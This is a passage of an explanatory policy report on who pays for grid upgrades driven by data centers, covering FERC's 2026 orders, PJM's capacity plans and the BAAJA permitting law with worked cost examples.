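The Energy Department wanted data centers to pay the full cost of the upgrade, but FERC did not propose that. FERC wrote that its finding on cost recovery agreements was not intended to "alter or call into question existing regional cost allocation methods." Commissioner Lindsay See wrote that the orders continue FERC's policy of rolling most network upgrade costs into the average rate, including the cost of upgrades for large customers.

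As with retail rates, averaging can also help other customers. In the example, the cooperative's bill would have fallen if the upgrades had cost less than $50 million a year. See acknowledged that the policy works for ratepayers only if upgrade costs stay reasonable. The orders would therefore require grid operators to consider cheaper options, such as equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, and to explain any decision not to use them.

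Averaging is harder to defend for regional lines. PJM divides half the cost of its largest lines among all its zones by peak demand, and the other half according to a calculation of which zones use the line. Customers in Illinois can therefore pay for part of a line that PJM needs mainly because of data centers in Virginia.

On July 17, consumer advocates from five states told FERC that its PJM order failed to address the allocation of network upgrade costs, as Howland reported. They were right, because a cost recovery agreement deals with data centers that don't arrive or use less power than planned, but doesn't change how costs are divided among regions and utilities.

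FERC had said in the June order that it can address cost shifts among transmission customers, while states decide how each utility passes its share on to households and businesses. It said the new data would help states decide. That answer works when the data center and the household are in the same state, but it doesn't help a household whose utility is paying for a data center in another state.

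FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, has proposed that data centers pay for their transmission connections. Chang cited the company's June 5 comments as part of the evidence FERC was gathering on customer protection. The value of such a rule would depend on whether "connections" included the upgrades to the shared network that concerned the advocates.

FERC also claimed less authority than Wright had said it had. It asserted exclusive control over transmission rates and how grid operators study requests for transmission service, but left retail sales and decisions about where to build data centers to the states. Chang hoped this would ease the states' concerns. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted, but the Department of Energy (2026) still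 applauded them.

### PJM's plan to cut off data centers first

The June orders dealt mostly with transmission, but the capacity shortage has probably done more to raise bills in PJM. FERC ordered PJM to report within 30 days on how it would find enough generation for large customers. PJM had been working on the problem since 2025, and in January 2026 its board decided to pursue a policy called "connect and manage." Under this policy, new data centers could connect without bringing new power supply, but PJM would cut them off first when the grid ran short.

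Such a policy could help other customers, because a grid operator doesn't need to buy a power plant for demand that it can switch off. It could also help developers who would rather accept a few interruptions than wait years for a new plant.

In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, saying the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

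The first objection is based on the states' authority over retail sales. Most data centers buy power from a local utility, so a PJM rule about which customers lose power first comes close to setting the terms of those sales.

The second objection probably concerns customers who use the grid in the same way. Two 300 MW data centers might draw the same amount of power on the same evening, and PJM would cut off only the one that hadn't brought new generation. PJM could reasonably answer that they differ because one added to the region's supply and the other made the shortage worse. FERC doesn't seem to object to interruptible service in general, since its June order proposed new transmission services for large customers willing to limit their use.

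FERC kept two small pieces of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reported that PJM would still change how it tracks and manages very large new customers.

The ruling leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). States can act, and Texas already has large users share in emergency power cuts. But PJM's 13 states share a capacity market, so if Ohio required its data centers to shut down first and Virginia didn't, Ohio households would still pay a price that depended on demand in Virginia.

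In an earlier case, PJM's market monitor asked FERC to make PJM's tariff define reliable service by whether the region has enough capacity as well as enough transmission. According to the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026), FERC rejected the complaint on procedural grounds but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues." Neither decision ruled out connecting data centers only when there is enough power for them, but PJM still has no such rule for ordinary connections.

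### Buying power for data centers that may not exist

PJM also planned to buy extra power outside its regular capacity auctions. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states had called for this in their January statement of principles. The administration later accused PJM of failing to implement that statement. They wanted new plants to have 15 years of price certainty. Utilities serving new data centers would pay, unless those data centers had brought their own capacity or agreed to let PJM cut off their power.

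This is close to the Ratepayer Protection Act's principle, but it applies to a cost that the bill probably wouldn't reach. A state can charge a data center for a plant its own utility builds, while PJM could buy new capacity for the whole region and assign the cost to the utilities whose customers made it necessary.

PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the costs, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

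The delay may have saved customers a lot of money. By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW instead of the 6,800 MW it originally targeted, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). At the $325 price from PJM's July auction, 15 years of payments would come to about $12.1 billion for 6,800 MW and $1.1 billion for 630 MW, though new plants might well cost more than that.

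A target that can fall by more than 90 percent in a few months is a weak basis for 15-year commitments, especially if nobody has settled who pays when a project disappears. The lower forecasts could also be wrong, and PJM could be short of power again if the data centers do arrive.

In its October filing, the Energy Department recommended tracking projects continuously, which would address part of this problem. Suppose PJM buys 1,000 MW for ten data centers of equal size and assigns each one's utility a tenth of the cost. If four of the data centers never open, their utilities would have to recover 40 percent of the cost from other customers. With up-to-date records, PJM could charge the full cost to the utilities serving the six that did open.

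Those six would then be paying for more capacity than they needed, and their owners would object. Tracking can show which customers are using power, but it can't eliminate the cost of an unnecessary plant. Developers would have to post enough security at the start to cover their share if they canceled.

### The November proposals

Grid operators had until August 17 to respond to the June orders, but they could ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own changes. The main proposals arrived on November 16, when a full extension would have ended.

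PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

Studying a data center and a nearby power plant together could reduce the upgrades each needs, because less power would have to travel over the rest of the grid. But FERC said in June that grid operators should study requests to connect large customers within 60 to 90 days, so PJM will have to persuade FERC that a combined study is worth the extra time. A combined study also wouldn't determine how to divide the cost of the upgrades.

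The June order gives other parties 30 days, until December 16, to respond to the filings. FERC normally has 60 days to act when a grid operator proposes changes to its own tariff, which would put its decisions around January 15, 2027. They could come later if an operator asked for a later effective date or if FERC needs more information. FERC will also have to take account of BAAJA's new provisions on transmission charges.

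## The permitting bill that Congress approved in December 2026

On September 30, the day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed in the Senate, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a much larger energy bill. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) mainly speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants, but it also makes data centers pay more for the transmission system. President Trump signed it into law on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

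Supporters say the law forces data centers to pay their fair share, which is reasonably accurate for transmission. But who pays for new power plants, which can cost far more, still depends mostly on the states, and the payment rule doesn't cover the capacity prices that have raised bills in PJM.

### Nine weeks from deal to law

The sponsors were Martin Heinrich, Mike Lee, Shelley Moore Capito and Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrats and Republicans on the Senate's energy and environment committees. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), lists their bill as S. 5653. They then moved the text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated House bill about taxes on legal damages that Representative Lloyd Smucker had introduced in March 2025, according to LegiList's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2025). Congress often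 reuses bills this way because the House then only has to accept the Senate's changes.

The Senate passed BAAJA 62 to 33 on November 19, about two weeks after midterm elections in which data centers were an issue nationwide. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), 15 Democrats voted yes, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. The only Republicans to vote no were Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Josh Hawley, whose own bill would have pushed data centers off the grid. The other 31 no votes must have come from Democrats and the independents who caucus with them, so about two-thirds of that group opposed the bill. The House approved it on the night of December 1, and the White House announced the result that night in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026).

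Only four Democrats had voted to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, so at least 11 of the 15 Democrats who voted for BAAJA had voted against taking up the earlier bill.

Heinrich had blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act because its standard was voluntary. His fact sheet on the new bill, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, says that data centers would pay "all of their associated transmission costs, rather than relying on a voluntary structure." Schumer had also asked in September for a legal requirement, and BAAJA contains one for transmission.

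Some Democrats had other reasons to vote for the bill. Whitehouse wanted to get more renewable energy built, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). The Democrats who voted no may not have objected to the data center rule. The sponsors' draft of the final text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also changes the law on environmental reviews, water pollution permits and endangered species, and any of those changes could have led Democrats to vote against the bill.

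### Which costs the law makes data centers pay

The payment rule, Section 2107 of the sponsors' amendment ("Ratepayer protection"), requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges, as Goggin and colleagues explain. Edwards reports that the bill directs federal regulators to impose this requirement, so FERC must do so. States can't vote it down, and FERC can already penalize utilities that depart from their approved transmission rates.

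This route also avoids the constitutional problem that limited the Ratepayer Protection Act, because FERC is a federal agency. The GRID Savings Act, a narrower bill from earlier in the year, also relied on transmission. It included an option for large companies to fund certain lines in exchange for transmission service, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The GRID Savings Act*.

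Goggin and colleagues at the consultancy Grid Strategies estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion toward transmission under BAAJA, $35 billion more than they might pay under current policy. Heinrich's office says the estimate covers a decade. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, supported the research.

The effect on a typical bill is small. An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, and Americans buy roughly 4,000 TWh of electricity a year. Spread evenly, the money would lower prices by slightly less than a tenth of a cent per kWh, or about $9 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh. The reduction would be larger where data centers cluster, and households might get more than an even share because utilities often divide transmission costs by peak demand. But the reduction would still be much less than the roughly $240 a year that PJM's capacity price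 now adds to the bill of a household drawing 2 kilowatts at the regional peak.

Some descriptions of the law are broader. Edwards writes that large data centers would have to cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need, and Heinrich said after the Senate vote that they would pay their fair share of "electricity and grid costs." These statements may partly refer to the Ratepayer Protection Floor, which Goggin and colleagues describe as a set of further policies in the bill that states could adopt. The climate group Evergreen Action, which supports BAAJA, presents the protections as minimum safeguards that go beyond what many states do now. Its *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) also says the bill keeps families from having to pay if a data center closes or never opens.

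The word "floor" suggests protection for every household. If states can decline to adopt it, households in states that decline are no better protected than they would have been under the Ratepayer Protection Act.

The size threshold and the start date also matter, but Edwards describes the covered customers only as large data centers, and the passage on data centers in Heinrich's fact sheet gives neither a number of megawatts nor a date. The start will depend on FERC, because utilities can't charge a new transmission rate until FERC accepts it. The law gives FERC a lot of other work too, and McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, writes that the main question for the agency is which of its new tasks to do first. FERC also has to rule on the proposals that grid operators filed in November.

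Those tasks overlap because a rule making data centers pay all their associated transmission costs is hard to reconcile with averaging most upgrades into everyone's rate. FERC may therefore have to revise the regional methods it left alone in June. Revising them would respond to the consumer advocates' complaint about its PJM order.

Whether the rule applies also depends on where a data center is. FERC doesn't regulate transmission rates on the main Texas grid, so the binding part of the law may not apply to most of that state. In much of the Southeast, retail customers buy power and transmission together at one price set by the state, and FERC has traditionally not regulated the transmission part of that price. Georgia's households would benefit much less if the new charge didn't apply to such sales.

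Even where FERC's authority is clear, a state commission decides how a utility passes transmission charges on to its retail customers. FERC can make sure that a utility serving a data center pays more and a neighboring cooperative pays less, but whether households near the data center also pay less will depend partly on their state commission. Edwards reports that states could use the revenue to reduce rates for existing customers.

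Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. This should make arguments about bills easier to settle, though it won't directly lower anyone's bill. Federal statistics mostly count data centers as commercial customers, along with shops and offices, so researchers have had to estimate data centers' effects from less direct information such as announced capacity and opening dates.

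### How it compares with the Ratepayer Protection Act

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Law since December 3, 2026 |
| Who has to act | State commissions and utilities that set their own rates | FERC, on transmission charges |
| Can they decline? | Yes, after a hearing | No, but states can choose whether to adopt the Ratepayer Protection Floor |
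| Customers | Data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site or campus | Large data centers |
| Costs | Generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | Transmission, with further protections left to states |
| Amount | The full incremental cost | All associated transmission costs |
| Extra revenue | No rule | Lowers other customers' transmission charges |
| If the data center closes | It still owes the full cost, and has posted security | Other customers have some protection, according to Evergreen Action |

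The Ratepayer Protection Floor leaves the choice to states, as the earlier Ratepayer Protection Act does. This makes it closer to that bill than BAAJA's transmission rule, which doesn't copy the bill's must-consider standard.

Neither law would protect households in every state from the cost of a new power plant. The Ratepayer Protection Act covered that cost but let states reject the standard. BAAJA binds FERC, which has little control over what a utility charges retail customers for its own power plants.

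### A 300 MW campus under the new law

Suppose a 300 MW data center campus connects to the transmission system from the earlier example, which costs $500 million a year and serves 5,000 MW. The upgrades the campus needs add $45 million a year. FERC could divide the total of $545 million in several ways.

| What the campus pays for | Campus pays per year | Others pay per year | Change for others |
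|---|---|---|---|
| The average cost of the whole system | $30.8 million | $514.2 million | +$14.2 million |
| Its upgrades only | $45.0 million | $500.0 million | None |
| Its upgrades and a share of the older system | $73.3 million | $471.7 million | −$28.3 million |

The first method resembles current policy. FERC has long allowed utilities to charge a customer the higher of the average cost and the cost of its upgrades, but not both. Charging both would explain why Goggin and colleagues call BAAJA a major shift in transmission pricing. It would also fit Evergreen Action's claim that data centers will pay more than the costs they add and that the extra money will lower everyone else's bills.

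The estimate that payments would nearly triple also suggests this, since the campus in this example pays about 2.4 times as much under the last method as under the first. But the example uses invented costs, and payments could triple in a region with expensive upgrades even if data centers paid only for those upgrades.

Households would pay different amounts for transmission under the two interpretations. If the campus pays only for its upgrades, other customers' costs stay the same, but if it also pays toward the older system, each new data center lowers those costs. A data center company could object that it would then be paying twice, and the objection would be reasonable if the upgrades also improved service for other customers.

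BAAJA could make a campus pay more of the cost of a regional line than the Ratepayer Protection Act could. In the earlier example of a $400 million line that a campus made necessary, a state that adopted the Ratepayer Protection Act's standard could charge the campus only $80 million. FERC approves the regional formula, so under BAAJA it could assign the whole $400 million to the campus if it decided the line was one of the campus's associated costs.

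The opposite is true for power plants. In the earlier example, a campus needed $900 million of new equipment, including a $750 million plant that its utility owned. BAAJA's transmission rule would apply to at most the other $150 million. If the campus closed after eight years and paid the same exit fee of three years' payments, other customers would still owe $475 million for the plant, even if the transmission rule had protected them from the full cost of the lines. The state could prevent this by adopting stronger protections.

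### How faster building could lower bills

The rest of BAAJA may affect household bills more than the payment rule does, because it is meant to increase the supply of power. Adding cheaper plants can lower wholesale prices for everybody, including customers who live far from any data center.

Several of the bill's changes make building faster. According to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026), opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue over it, down from five years. The shorter period should make projects easier to finance, since lenders worry that a court could cancel a permit after construction has started.

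The main obstacle to building power lines is often the number of governments that have to approve them. A long line needs approval from every state it crosses, whereas an interstate gas pipeline needs only FERC's approval and federal environmental reviews. Evergreen Action says power lines can take up to 17 years to permit, compared with under three for pipelines. BAAJA strengthens FERC's power to approve major interstate lines itself and lets FERC work on applications while the states are still reviewing them.

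Heinrich's fact sheet also describes requirements to plan lines within and between regions for future demand, to use technology that lets existing lines carry more power, and to connect new power plants faster. Wholesale markets would have to admit virtual power plants, which are groups of small sources, such as home batteries, operated together. Virtual power plants could help sooner than a new long-distance line because many of the batteries already exist and can supply power during the few hours when the grid is short of it.

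A separate section of the sponsors' amendment prohibits rights of first refusal, which let a local utility claim the job of building a new power line before competitors can bid for it. Competition could lower the price of new lines, but local utilities could lose profitable projects.

The research firm Rhodium Group published the most detailed estimate of the law's effects. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) models the main provisions in the 48 contiguous states.

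| Estimated effect in 2035 | Transmission provisions alone | All modeled provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average household savings | 1 to 2% of the bill | $41 to $66 a year |
| States with lower household prices | At least 39 | At least 46 |

With all the modeled provisions, average household prices fall by 3 to 4 percent, and households save $36 billion to $56 billion through 2035. The savings are largest when renewable energy is cheap, because new lines then let wind and solar replace older plants that burn expensive fuel. The researchers consider their results conservative because they left out other parts of the bill that would probably also lower prices.

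In as many as nine states, the transmission provisions alone might not lower power prices. One likely reason is that a new line lets a region with cheap power sell more of it to a region where power is expensive. This lowers prices in the expensive region but can raise them in the cheap one.

More gas pipelines would lower the price of delivered gas in most of the scenarios, but in the middle one they would also allow more exports of liquefied natural gas, which would temporarily raise gas prices in the 2030s. Electricity prices in some states would then be higher than without the law.

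Rhodium's estimate probably overstates the savings from the payment rule. Rhodium modeled the rule as a ban on shifting data centers' infrastructure costs to other customers. If that ban covers the cost of power plants, the savings depend on states adopting protections that BAAJA lets them decline. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much stopping the cost shift would save than of whether the law will stop it.

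The savings will also take time. Evergreen Action says the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its power grid but built only about 300 in 2024. Even with faster permits, companies have to buy land, order equipment and build the lines. PJM's customers will pay prices near the capacity cap until at least mid-2029, and few of the lines approved under the new law will probably be in service by then.

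The administration says the law will bring $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, according to Portuondo. Customers normally pay for what utilities build, so this spending will lower their bills only if the new equipment saves them more on fuel, market prices or other costs than they pay for it, or if it serves new customers who cover its cost.

### Would more power bring more data centers?

Critics argue that faster construction will attract more demand. On November 12, J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University sent congressional staff a memo, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026). They warned that the bill would speed up data center construction against voters' wishes with "little or no affordability benefit."

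The concern makes sense in a region like PJM, which bought 6,831 MW less capacity than it needed in July 2026. Suppose BAAJA leads to 10,000 MW of additional capacity there. If demand stays the same, the shortage ends and capacity prices should fall. But if easier access to power also attracts 8,000 MW of data centers that wouldn't otherwise have come, the region gains a net 2,000 MW and is still short by more than 4,800 MW. Prices could stay at or near the cap even with all the new plants supporters had hoped for.

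Evergreen Action, by contrast, argues that developers are already building data centers and that a slow grid pushes them toward gas, because they can get a gas plant approved sooner than a new transmission line. Developers have proposed about 90 GW of private gas plants at data center sites. Evergreen Action says they wouldn't need those plants if faster permits led to new lines that brought enough clean power to the grid.

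That argument is stronger on pollution than on bills. A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection doesn't add to PJM's capacity shortage, though it competes with utilities for gas and turbines. If it connected to the grid instead, it would add to demand. Other customers would benefit if the new power came online before the data center and the data center paid its share of transmission, but they could pay more if the data center came first.

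Rhodium's range of savings depends on the future costs of clean energy and fossil fuels, so it doesn't settle the critics' objection, which depends on how many more data centers companies would build if power were easier to get. Data center companies have offered to pay for power plants and accept stricter contracts in return for faster connections, which suggests that a lack of power is holding back at least some projects. Some of the new supply will therefore probably go to data centers that wouldn't otherwise be built.

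Still, Cha and Kircher's conclusion seems too pessimistic for transmission. If each new data center pays for its own upgrades and contributes to the older system, it lowers other customers' transmission charges. Their warning is more convincing for wholesale power in regions already short of it, because the payment rule doesn't stop a data center from raising the market price.

### What the law means for companies and its remaining critics

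Data center companies will pay more under BAAJA, but they may get power sooner. In the invented example, the strictest method costs a 300 MW campus about $42 million more a year than current policy would. That is about a fifth of the $210 million a year the campus would spend on electricity at 80 percent of full power and 10 cents per kWh. A company might still accept the extra cost to open a year earlier, because a campus that size can contain billions of dollars' worth of chips that earn nothing until they have power.

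According to *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026), published in the industry publication Data Center Frontier, the provisions could also change how companies negotiate with utilities, whether they build their own power supply, and how they deal with nearby communities. For example, companies have more reason to build a private plant if transmission costs more, and less reason if they can connect to the grid faster. Evergreen Action reports that the law also has the federal government help local communities evaluate proposed data centers. This could strengthen the position of towns that have had to rely on the developer's figures.

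Utilities also have mixed interests. They could build more lines and profit from them, but competitors might win some of that work, and utilities would have to collect the new charges from customers they are trying to attract. A utility that wants a data center in its territory is less able to offer it a discount if FERC sets the transmission charge.

The law has divided people who want cleaner energy. Evergreen Action calls it a hard-fought but imperfect compromise, and supports it mainly because wind and solar projects need new power lines. But faster permits also help gas pipelines, and the administration that will carry out the law has not been friendly to renewable energy. Portuondo expects Trump and the Democrats who helped pass the bill to argue over which projects are chosen.

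*Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* (DiGangi, 2026) reported the day after the House vote that Democrats were looking for further changes. Representative Josh Harder of California said the administration would pay "a very high price" if it continued what he called a political vendetta against solar and wind projects. Those projects matter for electricity bills as well as for the climate. Rhodium finds the largest savings where new lines carry a lot of cheap renewable power, and part of its estimate comes from BAAJA's provisions to make wind permits more secure. If the administration found other ways to block those projects, customers could pay for new lines without getting all the cheaper power meant to justify them.

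For data centers, the largest gap is new generation. Senator Schiff's bill would require large customers to guarantee new power, and Senator Van Hollen's would give priority to data centers that bring their own. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
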